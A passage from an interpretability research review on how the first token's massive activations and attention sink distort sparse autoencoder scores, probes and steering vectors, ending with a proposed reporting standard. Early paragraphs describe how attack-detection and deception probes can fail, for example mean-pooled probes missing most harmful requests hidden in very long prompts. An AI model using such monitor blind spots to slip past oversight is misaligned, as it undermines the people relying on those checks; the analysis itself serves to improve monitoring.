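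In the most serious failure in the Gemini study, a linear probe with mean pooling missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% in long ones. This failure has little to do with the first token. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the long attack prompts were produced in a similar way. In an average over 900,000 tokens, a 100-token request has a weight of about 1 in 9,000, and the first token in the running example would add a vector of length 0.003. Kramár and colleagues placed the harmful request at the beginning, at the end or before the last block of code, but their main results give a single error rate for all three.

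Taking the maximum score instead of the mean avoids dilution, and some of their probes that did so missed fewer than 2% of the long attacks. But a maximum is more vulnerable to a single extreme token. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe with weights of length 1 in an unrelated direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given vector. That gives a score of about 1.6 in magnitude for an ordinary token and 47 for the first, whose vector is much longer. If the first token's score is positive, it can be the maximum for every text, and the probe then cannot tell the texts apart.

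Training a probe on all positions usually prevents extreme scores at the first token, since turning the weights by about one degree is enough to bring that token's score to zero. If training excludes position 0, nothing pushes the weights to make that adjustment, and the probe can fail when it is later applied there, as can an SAE trained without the extreme tokens. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes only on replies, but their interface scores every token of a conversation. A very high score at the BOS token there could reflect only the length of its vector.

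## What the first token does to steering vectors

Unlike a probe, a steering vector changes the model's computation, so it matters how far the vector shifts the first token's activation and how this affects later tokens that use it as an attention sink.

### The same vector at two positions

Suppose an experimenter adds a steering vector of norm 50 at right angles to every activation. This rotates an ordinary token's activation, which has norm 100, by about 27 degrees, but rotates the first token's activation, which has norm 3,000, by only about 1 degree. After RMSNorm, the steering component has length 28.6 in the ordinary token and 1.07 in the first.

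The small change at position 0 still reaches every later token. In the earlier example, a head gives 75% of its attention to the sink and divides the rest among 1,000 ordinary tokens. The steered first token contributes $0.75\times1.07=0.8$ to that head's average (before the value matrix). Each ordinary token contributes 0.007, and all 1,000 together contribute 7.2. If the experimenter doesn't steer position 0, this head passes on only about a tenth less steering.

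The sink also weakens steering at the other positions. Attention weights add up to one, so if every token had norm 100, the head would pass on the full 28.6 regardless of its attention pattern, but with the sink it passes on about 8.

Near the output, the step-down blocks reduce the first token's norm to an ordinary size, so the steering vector can considerably change the prediction at that position. But the prompt normally already contains the second token, so this doesn't change the generated text.

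### Where researchers add the vector

Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the method as adding the resulting vector at one token position. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a later method, averages the differences over many pairs of prompts. Most studies read activations only at the final position of each prompt, according to *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), and then usually add the vector at all input positions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead averages activations over the whole prompt and steers only during generation.

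| Method | Positions read | Positions steered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | One pair of prompts, at one layer | One position |
| CAA, as described in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* | Last token | Every position during generation |
| Usual practice, according to *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction* | Last token | All input positions |
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* | Average over all prompt tokens | Each token during generation |

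Steering only the generated tokens does not affect the sink token, because the model computes and stores the prompt's keys and values before generation begins. Steering all input positions also steers the sink token at position 0, unless the experimenter excludes it.

### How steering can disturb the sink

Adding a steering vector of norm 50 hardly affects the sink token itself. If the sink's score of 8 is as sensitive to the vector as to the activation's own direction, the score falls by at most 0.13, which lowers the sink's share of attention from 75% to no less than 72%.

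The risk is much greater if the experimenter scales the vector to each token's norm. *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, adds a vector of length $\alpha\|h\|$ to an activation $h$, with $\alpha=1$ for its smallest model. If that vector is at right angles to $h$, it turns the activation by 45 degrees, however large $h$ is. At position 0 in the running example, the added vector would have length 3,000. The sink's score would fall from 8 to about 5.7 and its share of attention to 22%, even if the vector had no effect of its own on the score. *VERS* avoids this by steering only at paragraph breaks in the generated reasoning, and for the smallest model only from the 256th generated token onwards. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* also scales its vectors to each token's norm, but it too steers only during generation.

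Other operations carry different risks. Directional ablation removes an activation's component along a unit vector $d$:

$$h'=h-d\,(d\cdot h).$$

Ablating $d$ leaves the first token's activation unchanged if the two are at right angles, and deletes the sink's vector if $d$ points along it. *Angular Steering* (2025) keeps each activation's norm fixed and rotates only the part that lies in a given plane. If that part has length 60 at the first token, even a half turn changes the activation's direction by only about 2 degrees.

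Steering ordinary tokens changes their queries, which can weaken the sink more than steering the sink token does. When a vector turns an ordinary token by 27 degrees, the original part of its normalised activation shrinks by about 11%. If the vector has no other effect on the scores, the sink's score then falls from 8 to 7.2 and its share of attention falls to 56%. This can happen even if the experimenter excludes position 0 from steering.

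Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, measured this kind of change for vectors added directly to queries. If $r$ is the vector and $\lambda$ its strength, the difference between the scores of tokens $j$ and $w$ changes by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\;r\cdot(k_j-k_w).$$

In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, more so at higher strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems, from 75.2% to 22.5%. When Luo and colleagues removed the parts of the vector that caused the shift in attention, accuracy was 66.6% and most of the steering effect remained.

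CAA, which steers the residual stream, reduced accuracy further, to 14.0%. But it also changes keys, values and feed-forward blocks, so the cause is harder to identify.

In a head with a strong sink, the important tokens would normally include the first one. Luo and colleagues do not report the first token's share separately, but some of the lost attention had clearly been on ordinary words. For example, one steered model wrote that the price of a pizza was missing when the prompt stated it.

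### Contaminated mean differences

A steering vector, like a difference-of-means probe, can contain part of the first token's activation. This happens when researchers average activations over all tokens in each prompt and the prompts differ in length. Reading only the last token avoids the problem, unless that token's activation is also extreme. Subtracting activations position by position avoids it if both prompts start with the same BOS token.

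Inconsistent use of the BOS token can do the same even when the prompts are equally long, for example when only one set goes through a chat template that adds the token. How much this matters depends on the model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the text began with a BOS token. In the Gemma-3 models tested, they were still present without the token but much smaller. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that adding a BOS token left the positions and coordinates of massive activations unchanged in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, while in Mixtral-8x7B some of them moved to the BOS token. The same formatting mistake could therefore ruin a steering vector for Gemma-2 but hardly affect one for Llama-2.

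Suppose all prompts have 20 tokens, but only one set has a BOS token, whose activation has norm 3,000. That token contributes $3{,}000/20=150$ to the difference of means. If the content contributes 10 at right angles to it, scaling the difference to norm 50 gives a component of 49.9 along the BOS activation and only 3.3 along the content direction.

Adding this vector at position 0 does almost nothing, because it mainly changes the activation's length. At ordinary positions, it turns each token's activation towards the sink's direction, to a cosine of about 0.45. If attention scores rise in proportion to this cosine, each ordinary token's score increases from 0 to about 3.6. With 1,000 such tokens, the sink's share of attention falls from 75% to about 8%, ignoring any change in the queries. Subtracting the vector raises the sink's share to 99%, so the head does almost nothing. An experimenter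 could easily mistake either result for a side effect of the intended behaviour.

Ablating this direction would be worse, because it would reduce the first token's norm from 3,000 to about 200 and rotate the remaining vector by 86 degrees. Delisle and Tan's experiments with PC1 show that such a loss can be serious, at least in Qwen and Llama.

These are calculations from the example, and the literature seems to have no direct measurements of this contamination. The closest evidence concerns unusual prompts. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that a few pairs of prompts with very large differences can dominate the average. Scaling each difference to length 1 before averaging improved steering for 12 of 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. The largest gain, 6.5 points, was for a concept where a few differences were about ten times as long as the rest. The lengths varied less in Gemma 2 2B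 and Llama 3.3 70B, and in those models the variation did not predict whether scaling would help.

This correction wouldn't help if every pair had the same BOS mismatch, because each scaled difference would still point mostly along the first token's activation. It is safer to exclude position 0 from the average and check the cosine similarity between the final steering vector and the first token's activation.

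Reading activations from a single position can also capture the wrong token. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that activations at fixed positions often came from padding or end-of-sequence tokens. The researchers instead chose a specific token for each model, the closing parenthesis of the selected answer.

### Experiments on the sink itself

If the sink's direction matters as much as these calculations assume, turning an ordinary token all the way towards it should create another sink. Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, tested this in a Llama model fine-tuned to transcribe speech from sound and video. In one example, positions 0, 20 and 21 were sinks. They gave the token at position 10 the direction of the BOS token's activation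 but kept its original length:

$$h_{10}\leftarrow\|h_{10}\|\,\frac{h_0}{\|h_0\|}.$$

A new sink with massive activations appeared at position 10. Turning a vector preserves its length, so later blocks must have produced these massive activations, presumably through the usual amplification. When the tokens at positions 20 and 21 were instead turned towards nearby ordinary tokens, the sink and the massive activations there disappeared.

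These are complete replacements of a token's direction, so they don't show how large a partial change has to be to create a full sink. A steering vector of ordinary size might not be enough.

The extra sinks appeared during fine-tuning, often at markers that separate the audio and video. Anand and colleagues trained another version with a penalty on cosine similarity to the BOS token. The penalty removed the extra sinks, and the word error rate on heavily compressed video fell from 45.2% to 34.1%. With little compression, accuracy hardly changed. Weakening extra sinks can therefore help, but this is weak evidence about the effect of removing the one at position 0.

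Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, changed the amount of attention the first token receives and left its activation alone. They multiplied its attention weight $a_0$ by $\gamma$ and rescaled all the weights to add up to one:

$$a_0'=\frac{\gamma a_0}{1+(\gamma-1)a_0},\qquad a_i'=\frac{a_i}{1+(\gamma-1)a_0}\quad(i\ge1).$$

Multiplying the sink's attention weight $a_0$ by $\gamma$ and renormalizing is equivalent to adding $\ln\gamma$ to the sink's score. With $a_0=0.75$ and $\gamma=0.6$, the sink's share falls to 64% and the other tokens' total rises from 25% to 36%, while the proportions among them stay the same. A given $\gamma$ rescales the other weights more when $a_0$ is larger, so a sink is an effective place to intervene.

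In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adjusting attention to the first token helped more consistently than adjusting attention to the second, third, middle or last token. Increasing it improved sentiment classification, while decreasing it improved two question-answering tasks. The effect also varied between heads, so Han and colleagues used labelled examples from each task to select heads and $\gamma$. Average accuracy on seven classification tasks rose by 11.7 percentage points from 59.6%. Some of this probably reflects a weak starting point, since the largest gain, 22 points, was on a two-way classification task where the original model scored 44.6%, below chance.

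*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets the first token attend to the entire prompt at one layer, while every other token keeps the causal mask. This made the first token's activation, previously almost constant, depend on the prompt. Its similarity to the average activation of the other tokens identified the correct input among 500 up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance.

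The sink also weakened, with attention to the first token falling by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and by 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model became less accurate on average. Qwen3-VL scored 1.4 points higher than with the best alternative method, and Llama scored 3.6 points higher, though Llama did worse on one conversational task than with a plain prompt. So a large change to the sink is not always harmful.

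However, Zhu and colleagues used held-out examples to choose the layer for each model and task, which selects for changes that the model tolerates. A steering vector added without such tuning has no similar safeguard against changes that the model doesn't tolerate. Zhu and colleagues also note that OutRo, a related method, gained little from relaxing the mask alone.

The sink's value vector can matter even when it is short and nearly constant. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using images and written instructions. Its BOS token has massive activations and a short value vector. They edited only that value vector or the attention to it, and tested the robot on five simulated kitchen tasks.

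| Change to the BOS token | Successes out of 250 |
|---|---|
| None | 107 |
| Remove it from attention | 116 |
| Set its value vector to zero | 140 |
| Use its value vector from another observation | 107 |

The value vector acts like a constant bias. Swapping it for one from another observation made no difference to the total, but deleting it changed the robot's movements and raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points. A second run gave a gain of 6.0 points, only marginally distinguishable from chance. These results come from one version of one robot model, so the improvement may not carry over to language models. But they show why steering at position 0 can matter even in heads where the sink seems inactive, because the steering vector can change this shared bias and every later token then receives the change.

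### Choosing features for steering

Researchers can also steer with SAE features, but massive activations distort which features look important. Delisle and Tan used pairs of sentences with a singular or plural subject to test whether their corrected rankings selected more useful features.

They started from the 50 most important features in each SAE and chose up to five that best changed the verb. They then copied the strengths of these features from a sentence with the other kind of subject:

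$$h'=h+\lambda\sum_{j\in J}\left[z_j(h_{\text{donor}})-z_j(h)\right]d_j,$$

where $J$ is the set of chosen features, $z_j$ is a feature's strength and $d_j$ its direction. With $\lambda=1$, the edit copies the strengths exactly, and with $\lambda=2$ it doubles the change. An edit succeeded if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are", while a similar edit from a sentence with a different *non-subject* noun did not. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three SAEs per model.

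| Model | Standard ranking, $\lambda=1$ | PC1-aligned features dropped, $\lambda=1$ | Bypass, $\lambda=1$ | Standard ranking, $\lambda=2$ | PC1-aligned features dropped, $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 0 | 49.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 37.5 | 0 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 | 78.8 | 78.7 |

The correction clearly helps in the first three models. Gemma's ranking already contained mostly reproducible features, so the correction had little to improve there. The rates at $\lambda=1$ are low partly because the edit is weak. Doubling its strength made the corrected features far more effective, while the standard ones still failed. A single corrected feature did nearly as well as five.

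Delisle and Tan edited all positions in these four models, but this probably did not disturb the sink at position 0, because the causal mask makes the edit zero there unless the changed noun comes first. The standard features seem to have failed because they mostly reconstruct PC1, which carries little information about the subject's number.

The benefit varies by model and task. In a second version of the test, which edited the SAE's reconstruction, the success rate rose from 0% to 34.3% in GPT-2 and from 0% to 67.0% in Pythia-1.4B. But it stayed at 0% in Pythia-6.9B and fell slightly in Llama-3.1-8B, from 31.9% to 29.8%. On another task, identifying the recipient of an action, the correction raised GPT-2's success rate from 0.4% to 12.3% and other models' rates by about two points at most.

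### The first generated token

Steering can also have an unusually large effect on the first token the model generates, for reasons unrelated to massive activations. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate steering vector for each layer, keeping the rest of the model fixed, to improve the model's answers to mathematics problems.

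No attention or feed-forward blocks follow the last layer, so a steering vector added there mainly raises the scores of certain output tokens. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the token most aligned with the vector was "To". Although the vector was added at every position, probabilities changed most at the first generated token.

The softmax helps explain how one constant vector can have such uneven effects. Suppose the vector raises the score of "To" by 2. At the start of a solution, where "To" is plausible and might have a probability of 10%, its probability rises to 45%. In the middle of a sentence, where "To" rarely fits and might have a probability of 0.01%, it rises only to about 0.07%.

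Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt instead. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. This is strong evidence that much of the vector's benefit came from changing how the answer starts, which affects every later token.

The result was similar but weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the vector favoured "Step". When the model always chose its most likely token, appending "Step" worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbed the choice of later tokens.

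Steering one layer earlier was more effective in both models and relied less on a particular opening. In Qwen, the vector still favoured "To", but it also favoured line breaks, Python comment markers, and words such as "calculations" over "solution". More than half of its benefit remained when it skipped the final attention block, so it worked largely through the feed-forward block and the output scores. A last-layer vector's success on mathematics problems is therefore weak evidence that it represents reasoning, unless it also outperforms adding a suitable first word.

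## Whether results should be reported by position

SAEs, probes and steering vectors can all behave differently at the first token than elsewhere, yet researchers usually publish scores averaged over many positions. A reader can allow for this only if the researchers state which tokens the average includes.

### What developers disclose now

Lieberum and colleagues give the most complete account. They left the BOS token, the end-of-sequence token and padding out of both the training data and the scores for Gemma Scope, and computed the main scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They also published separate curves of error and splice loss by position. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) scored SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models with the same exclusions and amount of text, but did not break down their main evaluation by position.

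Both teams say they leave out special tokens when they average the results. From this, readers can tell which predictions count towards the splice loss, but not whether the reconstruction also replaced the BOS token's activation while the model ran. The difference can be large, as with Delisle and Tan's filtered SAE for Gemma-2-2B, where the extra loss was 0.73.

In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team removed activations with extremely large norms to keep SAE training stable. These activations appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. Without a stated cutoff, users can't tell exactly which tokens were left out of a given SAE's training.

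Benchmarks add another layer of choices. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compare more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, one of which is the loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the intact model's loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. The formula doesn't fix which positions the experimenter replaces or counts, and Karvonen and colleagues leave the details of implementation to an appendix. The score can also make a failure at the first token look small. If the intact loss is 3 and zeroing the activation raises it to 12, an extra loss of 0.73 lowers the score by only 8 percentage points.

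The token at position 0 also depends on the software. TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing activations, adds a BOS token by default, even for models trained without one. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) explains that attention heads tend to use position 0 as a resting state. But the default applies only when the user supplies text, and TransformerLens runs token numbers unchanged. Two people studying the same sentence in the same model can therefore have different tokens at position 0, a BOS token for one and the sentence's first word for the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, dropping position 0 removes either all the extreme tokens or only some of them, depending on whether a BOS token was added.

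### The score depends on the mix of tokens

The main reason to report results in more detail is how much an SAE's average score can change even when the SAE itself stays the same. Delisle and Tan scored one published SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of three lengths.

| Text length | Tokens scored | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
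| 128 | Without position 0 | 80.0% | 4.0% | 20.3% |
| 512 | All | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 512 | Without position 0 | 55.0% | 8.6% | 19.1% |
| 2,049 | All | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| 2,049 | Without separators | 31.6% | 12.2% | 17.8% |

The SAE looks five times worse on the longest texts than on the shortest when measured by total FVU, even though it reconstructs the content of the longest texts slightly better.

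The longest texts consist of several documents joined by end-of-sequence tokens, so they differ from the shorter texts in more than length. Leaving out these separators hardly changes the scores. When position 0 is left out, total FVU still doubles between 128 and 512 tokens, because the model's later extreme tokens remain.

PC1's share varies just as much between layers. In the same model, Delisle and Tan found shares of 21% at layer 1, 93% at layer 4 and 45% at layer 10. Suppose an SAE at each of these layers left 20% of the content unexplained. Their total FVUs would be about 15.8%, 1.3% and 10.9%, and a researcher comparing them might conclude that layer 4 is much easier to reconstruct.

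The mix of tokens can also create a false difference between layers where massive activations aren't the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, examined a common test that disturbs the early or late layers of a model and compares the damage on two kinds of text. They combined the results into one score,

$$[D_{\text{early}}(\text{maths})-D_{\text{early}}(\text{prose})]-[D_{\text{late}}(\text{maths})-D_{\text{late}}(\text{prose})],$$

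where $D$ is the drop in prediction accuracy. A positive score seems to show that the early layers are especially important for mathematics.

In Qwen2.5-7B, comparing solutions to maths problems with Wikipedia articles gave a score of +0.025. (The test moved each disturbed layer's output 20% of the way towards its average and scored predictions of the token three places ahead.) When the score was split by type of target token, whitespace scored +0.518 and every other type scored below zero. Whitespace made up 8.1% of target tokens in the maths texts and 2.5% in Wikipedia. Without whitespace, the overall score was −0.025.

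Whitespace explains the result much better than mathematics does. In three models, disturbing the late layers made a single space the top prediction at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths texts, so the models were right much more often when the correct token was a space. Even the sign of the result depends on the proportion of whitespace. Qwen's score would be +0.004 if both kinds of text had 5.3% whitespace, and −0.012 with Wikipedia's proportion.

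This is good evidence for breaking down averages, but not for doing so by position. The whitespace effect was positive in every quarter of the text and remained when Li and colleagues matched the positions of whitespace in the two kinds of text, so a breakdown by position alone would not have revealed the cause.

### Evidence from circuits

Research on circuits gives more direct evidence about position. A circuit is a small subset of a model's connections that is enough to perform some task. Automatic methods estimate how much each connection, or edge, affects the model's answer, and usually add up each edge's scores over all positions.

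*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with adding up an edge's scores across positions. An edge with scores of +100, −60 and −40 at three positions gets a total of zero, so the method discards it. An edge with a score of 100 at a single position also ranks below an edge with a score of 5 at each of 30 positions, which totals 150. The second problem is especially relevant to the first token, because an edge can have a large effect at that position only.

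They measured both problems in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must identify who receives an object. Preventing scores of opposite sign from cancelling changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%. Using each edge's largest score instead of the sum changed 17.5%. With the method held fixed, rankings from different samples of the data differed by less than 4%.

Their position-aware method also found smaller circuits that reproduced the model's answers about as well as circuits that ignore position. On a task about comparing years, the position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each of its edges at every position. The changes in ranking are therefore better evidence than circuit size that pooling results across positions is misleading, although neither result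 isolates the effect of position 0.

Haklay and colleagues advise against using raw position numbers for every dataset, because the same part of a prompt can fall at different positions. The subject may be "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another, which takes up more tokens and shifts everything after it. They therefore group tokens by their role in the prompt and have a language model assign the roles. These groupings worked about as well as ones designed by people, provided that the language model was also told which tokens most affected the answer. A later position such as 7 has no particular meaning across ordinary texts, but position 0 mostly avoids this problem because every text has exactly one first token.

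### Noise, sinkless models and masking

Splice loss by position is very noisy, as it was in Lieberum and colleagues' curves, but a report doesn't need a separate figure for each of 1,024 positions. It can group them into position 0, positions 1 to 9, and all later positions. Suppose the change in loss has a standard deviation of 1 across predictions, and that the changes are independent. With 2,048 texts, the standard error is then about 0.022 for position 0, 0.007 for positions 1 to 9 together, and 0.0007 for all later positions together. Reporting these three groups is therefore practical, although an effect of 0.01 at position 0 would still be too small to detect.

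Models without attention sinks may not need results reported by position. Among the seven models in Qwen Scope, the Qwen Team found extreme norms mostly in two older ones. The newer Qwen3.5 models use gated attention in some layers, which may explain the difference, though the team didn't test this. In the image model DINOv2, Delisle and Tan found that built-in register tokens reduced the largest norm among the image patches from 57 times the median to 1.7 times. With registers, total FVU was 42.8% and content FVU was 44.1%, so reporting both added little.

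A researcher has to look at position 0 before deciding that it doesn't matter, and finding an ordinary norm there isn't enough. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model whose largest activation was only 92 but which had nearly as many attention sinks as the standard design. A better test is to replace the activation at position 0 alone and measure how later predictions change.

Masking the BOS token, which carries no text, and reporting one score for all other positions seems simpler than either. This is reasonable for a study of how an SAE represents ordinary words. It is less suitable when the researcher puts reconstructions back into the model, because later tokens still depend on the BOS activation, which the score leaves out.

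Masking special tokens does nothing when the sequence doesn't start with one. Qwen-2.5-7B normally has no BOS token, so the mask leaves its extreme tokens in the average. The better objection to reporting by position is that those tokens aren't all at position 0.

### Position, token type or norm?

The table compares how well three obvious methods should separate the extreme tokens from the rest, based mainly on Delisle and Tan's measurements. They did not test a norm cutoff on the Llama model, so the two entries for that case are predictions.

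| Model | Position 0 against the rest | Special tokens against the rest | Large norms against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no BOS token | Works | Finds none of them | Works |
| Llama-3.1-8B with BOS token | Works | Works | Should work |
| Llama-3.1-8B without BOS token | Misses later ones | Finds none of them | Should work |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Misses later ones | Finds none of them | Works, with a recomputed average |

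A finer division by token type, such as one that separates full stops, would be more useful than a mask for special tokens. But in Llama-2-7B only the first full stop is extreme, so dividing by type alone would group it with many ordinary ones. Token type is most useful when the measure depends on what the model has to predict, as in the whitespace example.

Norm is the most direct way to identify the extreme tokens, wherever they are in the sequence. The exact cutoff often matters little. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median in Qwen3-8B-Base, and at layers 7 and 18 all three removed the same share of tokens and gave identical scores. But at layer 30, the highest cutoff removed none. A group defined by norm can therefore contain different tokens at different layers, which makes layers harder to compare than when grouping by position, since position 0 is the same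 token at every layer.

Splitting by norm also has a less obvious trap. FVU compares the SAE's error with the distance from an average, and that average may still include the extreme tokens. With the same symbols as in the formula for PC1's share ($p$ for the fraction of extreme tokens, $M$ for their distance from the others and $s^2$ for the others' variance), the ordinary tokens' variance around the pooled average seems to be

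$$s^2+p^2M^2 .$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $p$ is about 1.9% and $M/s$ is about 200, so the apparent variance is about 15 times too large and the FVU is too low by the same factor. Delisle and Tan's results for ordinary tokens give a ratio of 21, with a total FVU of 1.4% and a content FVU of 27.8%. For GPT-2, the formula predicts a ratio of about 1.4, which matches the measured scores of 9.4% and 13.6%. The displaced average therefore seems to explain all of the gap in GPT-2 and most of it in Qwen.

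Their test of Qwen3-8B-Base avoided the problem by also removing the extreme tokens from the data used to calculate the average, which helps explain why the ratio fell almost to 1 at layers 7 and 18. Anyone who reports a score for "ordinary tokens" should do the same, however they choose those tokens.

Position is the best basis for a standard report, because it needs no cutoff and gives the same groups for every layer. But the report should also count the large-norm tokens outside position 0, so readers can tell when the split by position has missed any.

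### What a minimum report could contain

None of the researchers discussed here asks for all of the following information. The list is a proposal, though Delisle and Tan already report total and content FVU side by side, and Li and colleagues propose a similar protocol for types of predicted token. The boundary after position 9 is a rough choice based on the steep early rise in Lieberum and colleagues' error curves.

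| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Context length | Tokens per text, and whether a text can contain several documents |
| BOS setting | Whether a BOS token was at position 0 in training and in testing |
| Excluded tokens | The rule and any cutoff, given separately for training, scoring and replacement |
| Position 0 | Typical norm, typical length of the error, and the splice loss from replacing this position alone |
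| Positions 1 to 9 | FVU and splice loss |
| Position 10 onwards | FVU and splice loss, with the share of tokens whose norm exceeds ten times the median |
| All scored tokens | Total FVU, content FVU and PC1's share of the variance |

"Position 0" here has to mean the first real token, not padding.

FVU is missing from the row for position 0 because it can be almost meaningless there. With a fixed BOS token, the activation at position 0 is the same in every text, so its variance around its own average is zero and the FVU is undefined. Without a fixed BOS token, the FVU depends heavily on which average is used. In the running example, an error of length 95 gives an FVU of 0.1% when measured against a pooled average about 3,000 away. If the activations at position 0 vary by only about 100 around their own average, the same error gives an FVU of 90% when measured against that average. The length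 of the error compared with the typical norm of an ordinary token is easier to interpret.

Papers should report the splice loss at position 0 as two numbers, one for the prediction made at that position and one for the average over all later predictions. The first shows whether the SAE has lost information about the next word. The second shows whether it has damaged something that later predictions depend on, such as the sink. A model can tolerate one kind of error and not the other, and a single average over the text would mostly reflect the error in later predictions.

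Most of this takes little extra work. A researcher who has calculated FVU and splice loss already has the error and the loss at every token, and only has to average them within groups of positions. Replacing position 0 alone takes one more run of the model on the same texts.

For probes and steering vectors, a shorter version would be enough. Researchers would state the context length, the BOS setting, and which positions the probe reads or the vector changes, and they would report the main result with and without position 0.
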